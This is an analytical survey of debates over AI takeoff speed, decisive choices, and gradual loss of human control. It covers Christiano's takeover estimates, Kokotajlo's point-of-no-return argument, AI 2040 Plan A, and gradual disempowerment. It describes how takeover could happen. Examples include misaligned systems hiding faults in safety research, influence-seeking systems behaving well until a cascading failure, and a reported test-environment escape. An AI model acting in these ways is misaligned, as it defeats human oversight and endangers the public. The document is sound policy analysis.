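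In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look at what happens after a laboratory has built something. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They separate the invention of methods, such as large language models, from the development of products, and both from people's decisions to use them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds the last step in their scheme, diffusion, in which organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

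One of their examples is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. They were on sale for nearly a year while hardly any ChatGPT users chose them, and use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. A product decision ended that delay, but other delays are much longer. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electric power, and Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, cites self-driving cars, which took decades because the technology had to be improved through use.

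The slides also compare how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125–0.875%, the range Narayanan gives. The figures come from 2024 research, and use has grown a great deal since, but the number of users is still a poor measure of how much work has changed.

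This view leaves little room for a decisive moment. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give its core claim as the idea that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long series of decisions separates development from deployment. Hospitals, regulators, employers and courts make some of those decisions. Even AI that improved itself would not remove the limits on progress, because many of them lie outside the system. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, and more capable AI would not change the institutions that have failed to replace it.

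This view also helps explain why the famous stories come from people who expect sudden change. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people from the *AI 2027* side often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When pressed for a scenario of 2035 or 2045, they decline because they think the outcome depends on human choices that nobody can foresee. If people who expect gradual change mostly refuse to write scenarios, the published ones will lean towards sudden change, whichever view is correct.

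The 2025 guide states that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that was much easier to defend then than it is now. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan separated the idea into delegating tasks to AI, automating them, faster progress, and an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. If a researcher delegates a task but spends half the old time checking the result, that task goes only twice as fast. If the task was a fifth of the job, the whole job goes 11% faster. An explosion requires much more, because gains must speed up further progress enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

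By November the two had founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, accept the potential and neglect the obstacles. Others defend existing institutions as if these could not change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, one side assumes that superintelligence will cure nearly everything and the other stops at the fact that drug trials take years, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster.

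Kapoor and colleagues now take self-improvement seriously and want to measure it. They accept that progress has been rapid on tasks with easily checked answers, which most evaluations use. But when they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way, but it will soon be out of date because models change every few months, and they plan to repeat the test regularly.

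### The gentle singularity

The continuous view also has supporters who expect far more of AI. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a blog post titled *The Gentle Singularity*. A singularity is a time when technology changes too quickly for people to foresee what comes next. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that daily life felt much the same. In his account, people marvel at a new ability, then take it for granted and ask for the next. He expected AI that could find novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027.

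Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is correct for an exponential. If something doubles every year, it will always grow 32-fold in the next five years and was always 1/32 of its current level five years ago, so no date on the curve is special. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as in the original forecast for *AI 2027*, some years are unlike all the earlier ones. Altman allowed for a similar speedup, writing that AI was already helping to build better AI and that research might one day fit a decade of progress into a year or even a month.

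At that speed, "gentle" means only that there is no sudden jump. The word also suits a company that intends to keep building, since a process with no special moment has no obvious stopping point. That is a reason to be cautious about Altman's tone, but it has no bearing on whether progress is smooth.

### Christiano in 2026

Christiano is the best example of someone who expects continuous progress and still sees great danger. In November 2026 Christiano, who wrote *Takeoff speeds*, was giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. By then Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening of the first lecture, where Christiano described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge, and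 anyone who tried to stop them would do about as well as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development went at full speed. Christiano also saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

A week later, in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers press on without costly precautions. If takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to takeover within the year. These are one person's judgements, given as a private citizen and without a published model, but they carry weight because Christiano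 had been the best-known critic of the fast-takeoff view.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by the evaluator METR that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. In the second lecture, Christiano asked what would happen if machine learning went the way of mathematics. The Canadian news site BetaKit, in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), adds that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts far more money and attention.

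The surge in mathematics shows how steady progress can feel like a jump. An AI solves a problem only once its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. If hundreds of open problems are about equally difficult, a modest, predictable improvement can bring them all within reach in the same few weeks. Mathematicians would experience a sudden break even though the models had improved no faster than before. If the tasks that make up AI research are also similar in difficulty, its automation could come just as abruptly.

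### What is left of the contrast

A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 test. If superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output has grown by about 3% a year until now, output would have to grow 83% in the coming twelve months to complete a four-year doubling by then. Growth of 37% a year would complete one by late 2028, and 25% a year by late 2029. So the takeoff might still count as slow, but only because factories, power stations and robots take time to build after superintelligence exists. In 2018 Christiano expected the economy to be transformed before then, in a way everyone would notice.

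People who accept that powerful AI may come soon can still disagree about how soon it will change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect its effects on the real world to take a very long time. As a yardstick, Cotra proposes imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year. People who agree about what AI can do in 2028 could still give answers as far apart as two and a hundred.

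The gap between the camps has narrowed on AI research itself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who doubts that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that a serious plan is needed at either probability. They still differ greatly on the most likely course. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

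Continuous progress helps a government or a safety team only if each step lasts long enough to act on. On the slower path in the table, growth is 6% in year 2, which an official might well put down to an ordinary boom, and 96% four years later, after roughly the length of one parliament. Christiano's own proposal has the same problem. Christiano says developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within those same twelve months, and doubts that the people in charge would notice in time that things were going wrong.

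Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concedes that nobody is likely to face a single yes-or-no decision, because control would slip away gradually. But Mowshowitz still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, just as one can say that self-improvement has clearly begun without saying exactly when it started.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that slow institutions slow AI down too. A hospital that takes ten years to write rules for a new system may also take ten years to install it. This is a good answer for dangers that arise through use, but it fails if a system can be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. Christiano believes this is possible, and that people might have very little chance of controlling a superintelligence even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. The two continuous views now disagree less about jumps than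 about whether AI must spread through the rest of society before it can do great harm.

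## The view that gradual progress still passes through decisive choices

AI can improve gradually while people still face all-or-nothing choices about it. A company releases a system or holds it back, and a government signs an agreement or refuses, even when the system is only slightly better than the last one. Some writers accept most of Christiano's picture of gradual improvement but still expect a few choices along the way to determine much of what happens later, because nobody will be able to undo them.

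Gradual progress can still be fast, so the choices may also come close together. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than those around it, but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison refers to Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

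### How a small lead could be enough

Long before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano had suggested. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate the world.

The argument is an analogy with military history. Kokotajlo believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten everyone in 1910 combined. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

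The usual objection is that a project could pull that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that it only needs to keep its discoveries secret. Suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, the leading project hoards 10 of its own, and the runner-up hoards 8. After three years the leader has 300 ideas and the runner-up has 294. The public produced nine times as many ideas as the leader, but the leader's advantage over the runner-up still grows every year.

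Secrets can leak, as when Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than an entire economy can, especially if it only has to keep them for a few years.

In the example that ends the 2019 post, the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. He assumes progress is 10 to 100 times faster, so the correct range is 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so his example works only towards the upper end of his assumptions.

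### The arithmetic of leads

If capability multiplies by *g* each year, a developer *t* years ahead of a rival is *g*^*t* times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes it √*g* times as capable.

| Growth in capability | Value of a six-month lead | Lead needed to be ten times ahead | Time a rival needs to close a 1.4-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.4 times | 3.3 years | 6 months |
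| Grows tenfold every year | 3.2 times | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| Grows a hundredfold every year | 10 times | 6 months | 4 weeks |

The same calendar lead matters more as growth speeds up, and so does a pause. A leader that stops for one month forgoes a 1.06-fold gain in capability if capability doubles yearly, and about a 1.5-fold gain if it grows a hundredfold yearly. A project with a six-month lead can use at most six months for caution before its rival catches up. So even when progress is gradual, the leader can face a decisive choice between caution and keeping its lead.

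But the table's last column shows a problem with the 2019 argument, which Kokotajlo himself identified in his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). "My original argument was wrong," he wrote. He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

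Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The gap grows from 30 metres at 10 metres per second to 90 metres at 30 metres per second, but it is always three seconds. Likewise, a leading project keeps the same calendar lead if every project makes all its own progress. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, he compares the effect to a strong wind pushing both cars. The gap in metres grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

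Whether one project can dominate in a gradual takeoff depends heavily on how much of the progress is secret. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to dominate. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in months, he answered "Maybe." If it does, faster progress shortens both the lead a project has and the lead it needs, measured in months, by the same proportion, so acceleration alone doesn't help the leader. He still thought dominance was more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, because spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as research.

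### Points of no return

By the time of the review, Kokotajlo was less interested in when one actor could dominate the world than in when everyone else would lose the chance to prevent a disaster. In a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argued that people planning their careers around AI risk should care about the point of no return. He defined this as the day people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so.

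That day could come years before AI controls anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously.

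The date of the point of no return also depends on what people can do. A government that can switch off data centres may still have time to act when one that must first pass a law does not. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, and that this may already have started.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch other ways the Sable story could have begun. In one, no breakthrough comes. AI gradually takes on more of the economy and works alone for longer periods. The systems often pursue aims that nobody quite intended, and people patch the problems as they appear. This mostly works until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the world passes a threshold without anyone noticing. From then on, AI systems acting together would succeed if they tried to cut people out.

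On that Tuesday the systems are hardly better than they were on Monday. The final outcome now depends on what they want, but nobody made a decision that day to allow this. The choices that led to it came earlier, when a port let AI run its cranes or a bank let it approve loans, and each may have been sensible on its own. The Tuesday story therefore supports the idea of a point of no return but counts against the idea that someone will face a decisive choice.

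Cotra suggests a milestone that would be easier to see. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could still run the power plants, mine quartz and make more chips. Until AI is self-sufficient, getting rid of people would also end its own growth. But people could lose control well before then, because a system that still needs workers may be able to pay or deceive them.

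### Handing over the work

The choice AI companies most often describe as decisive is whether to let AI build its successors. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that this was "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do", according to Futurism's *Risky Business*. He said that once no person is involved in the process, people may not know what the systems are doing or whether anyone still controls them.

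Companies are handing over the work in pieces, not on a particular day when the last person steps out, as Kaplan's description suggests. They already use large models to train smaller ones, which they call distillation. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI was writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company had fully automated its research. Engineers don't announce that they have stopped reading every line of that code, and teams don't announce that they have started letting AI pick the next experiment. There may be no decision to date unless a company requires a named person to approve every training run, since it would then have to repeal that rule.

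According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the research agenda Anthropic published in May includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. The drill would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Anthropic therefore seems to expect at least a recognisable emergency, since a drill is useful only if people can tell when the real event has started.

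Kokotajlo mainly worries about the chain of trust that this handover creates. People would have to trust the final system because its predecessor gave it the right goals, trust that predecessor for the same reason, and so on back to the present. He thinks the first link is already broken, because today's systems are not aligned. Even if each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, ten handovers in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance, they would all succeed about 90% of the time. Few of the people approving any one handover would feel that they were deciding the future.

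Checking each generation would help, but companies may delegate the checking too. Safety research largely means looking for faults in AI systems, and a misaligned system doing that work would have reason to hide them. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo warned of failures that become obvious only when it is too late. A company might first delegate experiments, then the design of new methods, and finally the decision about whether the results are good enough. That last step is the hardest to reverse, because people no longer have an independent reason to stop. Yet Kokotajlo also wants to delegate safety research. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years.

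### Who controls the strongest systems

The decision with the longest-lasting effects may be about who holds power. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) is about lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Most political arrangements fade because rulers die and their successors want other things. AI systems don't age, and people can copy them exactly, so a regime that used them to enforce its rules might last as long as the systems kept running.

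Lock-in could start on a definite date or happen slowly. Kokotajlo points out that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalise them and give one person control of all the strongest AI. He also imagines a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly favours its maker's preferred candidate. Each conversation would have a tiny effect, but together they might put the same people in power as a coup would. Either route is decisive because the result is hard to reverse, and a slow start doesn't make reversing it easier.

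### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Its turning point is an agreement that governments openly choose to make, not a technical breakthrough.

Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates debate five options.

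| Option | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| Plan C | Slows by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| Plan B | Slows a little and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even strikes |
| Plan A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| Plan S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Plan C can last only as long as the American lead, and Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve the safety problems. In the scenario, the new president chooses Plan A. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

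Under the deal, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Companies must publish all their research and training methods, but not their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Customers' conversations stay private.

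Both governments can also destroy the data centres built after the deal, using switches installed for the purpose. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other could easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

The governments raise a shared limit on AI capability each year, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The governments also bargain over economic growth. If the American economy grew 150% a year and China's 100%, the American economy would grow by a factor of (2.5/2)^10, or about nine, relative to China's in a decade.

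Meanwhile, many expert-level AI systems work on alignment in closely guarded data centres. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the results, they hand over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders still run daily policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. The plan still includes a handover that may be impossible to reverse, but puts it about ten years later, when people should have much better evidence about the systems they are trusting.

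Kokotajlo told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that the agreement would resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact despite deep mistrust. He doesn't picture a single signature, and the process he describes is closer to what historians call a critical juncture than to the committee vote in *AI 2027*.

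### Would governments do it?

Semafor found that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The AI Futures Project chose that premise openly. Astral Codex Ten says America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. In the story, China agrees because it shares some of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The scenario can therefore help readers judge what such a deal would do, but it isn't evidence that a president would seek one.

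The AI Futures Project also considers Plan A unlikely, giving it or something like it a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry it out. His own estimate of Plan A's likelihood rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems in July 2026. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course to people who would probably not listen. Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

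Other critics doubt particular political assumptions. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and asks why nobody in the story takes over the AI companies. Many voters dislike the companies, the government already has legal powers it could use, and a candidate who promised a takeover would have a simpler message than one who promised a verified slowdown. The omission is serious because a takeover would be as decisive as the treaty and would concentrate the power that Plan A is supposed to spread.

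The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the scenario reinforces a harmful idea of a race with China. He would rather say that nobody can win such a race, since the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that his team had used the idea because policymakers in Washington already think that way. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Under this plan, several years of ordinary legislation would achieve much of what one bargain achieves in the scenario.

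The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues the opposite and accuses him of misrepresenting the proposal, though it calls Ngo's and Davidson's criticisms constructive.

Davidson worries about what happens if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while computing power keeps growing, to about 100 times its starting level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times the computing power makes research only about ten times faster, in which case the explosion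 would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

The switches are the AI Futures Project's answer to this. They would work only if a government was prepared to use them, and Kokotajlo expects that destroying the other side's data centres would provoke retaliation and crash the economy. They would also not affect the software advances that Forethought expects to build up during the pause. Such a slowdown therefore gives people more time to decide, but each decision to keep to the agreement matters more than the last.

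## The view that many actors shape the outcome and none leads

Plan A depends on two governments that can speak for almost everyone who builds AI. Other writers doubt that anyone will be able to do that. In their scenarios, companies, officials, voters and AI systems make many small choices. Most are sensible on their own, but together they leave people without control of the future.

### Measurable goals and cascading failures

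In *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can score the answer within a few weeks. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it would widen the gap between our ability to pursue easily measured goals and our ability to pursue other goals. Police forces, for example, would get much better at reducing the number of reported crimes, whether or not crime fell.

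People would notice some of these problems and correct the targets. If a police force met its target by discouraging complaints, the government could measure something else. But the systems would eventually become too complex for people to correct on their own, and the AI that helped them would itself be pursuing measurable targets. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" where people agree that things have gone wrong.

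The scenario in the other half of the essay ends abruptly. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and a system that seeks influence for itself has a good reason to perform well. Testers would therefore have trouble telling it from a system that just does its job. Christiano imagines such systems behaving usefully for years, until society could no longer recover if they all stopped at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail, which worsens the shock and causes more systems to fail.

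Christiano calls the simultaneous failure of many automated systems a correlated automation failure. Suppose ten vital systems, such as those running power grids and payments, each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 1 in 10^20. If all ten run on the same AI model and react to a shock in the same way, that chance could be close to 1 in 100.

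The shock that starts the sudden collapse may not matter much, because another would have had the same effect. Suppose society can recover from a shock of size 100 today, and this limit falls by 5 a year as people hand more work over to AI. Most years bring a shock of size 10, and one year in ten brings a shock of size 40. The large shock becomes fatal after 12 years and the ordinary one after 18. There is a 47% chance that a large shock causes the collapse in the six years between, and if none does, an ordinary one causes it soon afterwards. The shock therefore sets the date of the collapse but is hardly a turning point.

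People could not easily take the work back before the collapse either. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the handover to delegating to 100 billion employees. The new workforce would be far more powerful than the people who hired it and could stop them from undoing the change. By then, most actors in the world would be AI systems, and they would not want the change undone.

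This view assumes that companies deploy AI widely before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano accepts that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the familiar picture, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

### Companies that serve one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks a world of many actors could go wrong at any takeoff speed. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells one story several times with different details.

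In the original version, technology companies sell management software that turns out to do nearly all of a manager's work. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network a production web. It sells people goods so cheaply that nobody can prove harm in court, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The web slowly uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

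In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

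If Critch is right, a single company's choice matters little, because a chief executive who refuses to sell the management software only leaves the market to a competitor. This may hold even in a fast takeoff. In Critch's fastest version, a company releases software for building automated trading organisations, and within 150 days these organisations have deals with almost every major firm. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become nearly 7,800 in five days if none shut down. One of the three organisations pulls ahead, but they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it instead of fighting.

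However, competition can't explain these endings by itself. A fully automated company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could be just as efficient as its rivals and still pay out its profits, which the shareholders would spend on food and water. Critch's companies go wrong because their real objectives came out of training and nobody understands them. The stories make a good case that competition could spread such a fault and block its repair, but they assume that the fault exists to begin with.

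### When taxes no longer come from workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not make that assumption. They argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Armies need recruits who will obey orders. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because a belief that ruined its believers lost the people who spread it. If AI could do the work, fight and pass on ideas, these constraints would weaken together.

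Taxes are the easiest example to follow. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it stops paying payroll tax for that worker. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this money usually funds pensions and health care, so these programmes lose income just as more people need them. The government can make up the difference by taxing the profits from AI. The table below shows an invented economy that taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 15%.

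| Stage | Output | Wages | Tax on wages | Tax on other income | Total tax | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| Partly automated | 200 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| Almost fully automated | 400 | 20 | 6 | 57 | 63 | 10% |

In the partly automated economy, wages have fallen by a third but the government collects 50% more revenue than before, so a finance minister would see no crisis. The result is worse if foreigners own the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign multinational runs the AI, charges local companies a licence fee and books the income abroad. With no tax aimed at that income, 13.1% of the country's output left each year. Ordinary corporate tax recovered almost nothing, but a levy on AI revenue worked well. If half of the non-wage income in the table's partly automated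 economy escaped tax in this way, total revenue would fall back to 24, with many more people out of work.

Next, the government, which used to rely on taxes from its citizens, pays them an income out of the AI taxes. Good schools and healthy workers no longer bring in much revenue, while data centres do. A strike by people whose work nobody needs has little effect, and AI surveillance could help the police break up protests before they grow. Nobody decides to end democracy at any stage. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend even more on the goodwill of the state.

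Their main evidence is the history of rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can therefore ignore their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their citizens' weak political rights are the better warning. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income doesn't always have this effect. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass the law while they still depend on their voters. If this is right, there is a critical juncture of some years in which people can still secure their share, but no single vote settles the outcome.

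### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that society seems too passive in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a scenario by Kasirzadeh where manipulation, surveillance, economic trouble and other harms slowly add up to a collapse. Nearly all the feedback in both makes matters worse, and hardly any of it comes from people fighting back. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals who now stand to lose their jobs may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were, but they could face an opposing bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry.

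Jedlička calls the possible result a social singularity, a sudden break in society that is caused by expecting superintelligence and may happen before it arrives. It resembles a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. If enough people believe that superintelligence is near, they may start a political upheaval that delays or prevents it. A gradual scenario can therefore still have turning points, brought about by crowds and elections rather than a committee.

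The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they will aim badly. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest. These writers predict that resistance will fail, as the early machine-breakers did. Jedlička argues more strongly that nobody can rule out a successful revolt, since revolutions often surprise even their participants. But a failed revolt could also entrench the companies, so the possibility of revolt makes the future less predictable but not safer.

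### Ways to tell a story without a leader

A decisive moment is hard to leave out of a scenario, even a gradual one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent and no single defining event, but its definition of the same risk ends with a critical event that triggers a catastrophe.

Scenario writers can invent companies that each stand for several real ones. Readers can follow three names more easily than a whole industry, and they still wonder which will win. But an invented company has no track record to help predict its behaviour. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog commented that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all behaved differently, so a scenario should change depending on which of them is ahead.

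Other writers use whole institutions as characters. In Critch's story of a flash war, Country A and Country B each threaten automatic retaliation to deter the other, until a faulty detector sets off a war that kills everyone. The mechanism is clear, but the countries have no generals, parliaments or doubters who might have objected. Anthropic tells two stories about 2028 in much the same way, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which the Chinese Communist Party is close behind. Anthropic does include a decision, since it argues that the result depends on whether American policymakers tighten chip controls now. Those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason for some caution about how neatly the two futures divide.

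Dated snapshots make it easier to follow many actors at once. The Centre for Future Generations writes its scenarios as year-by-year storylines and points out where policymakers have choices to make. It also treats the number of actors and the speed of progress as separate variables, so its set includes both centralised and decentralised futures. The Government Office for Science describes a single year, 2030, with little suspense. However, dates make a decade of erosion look like a handful of events.

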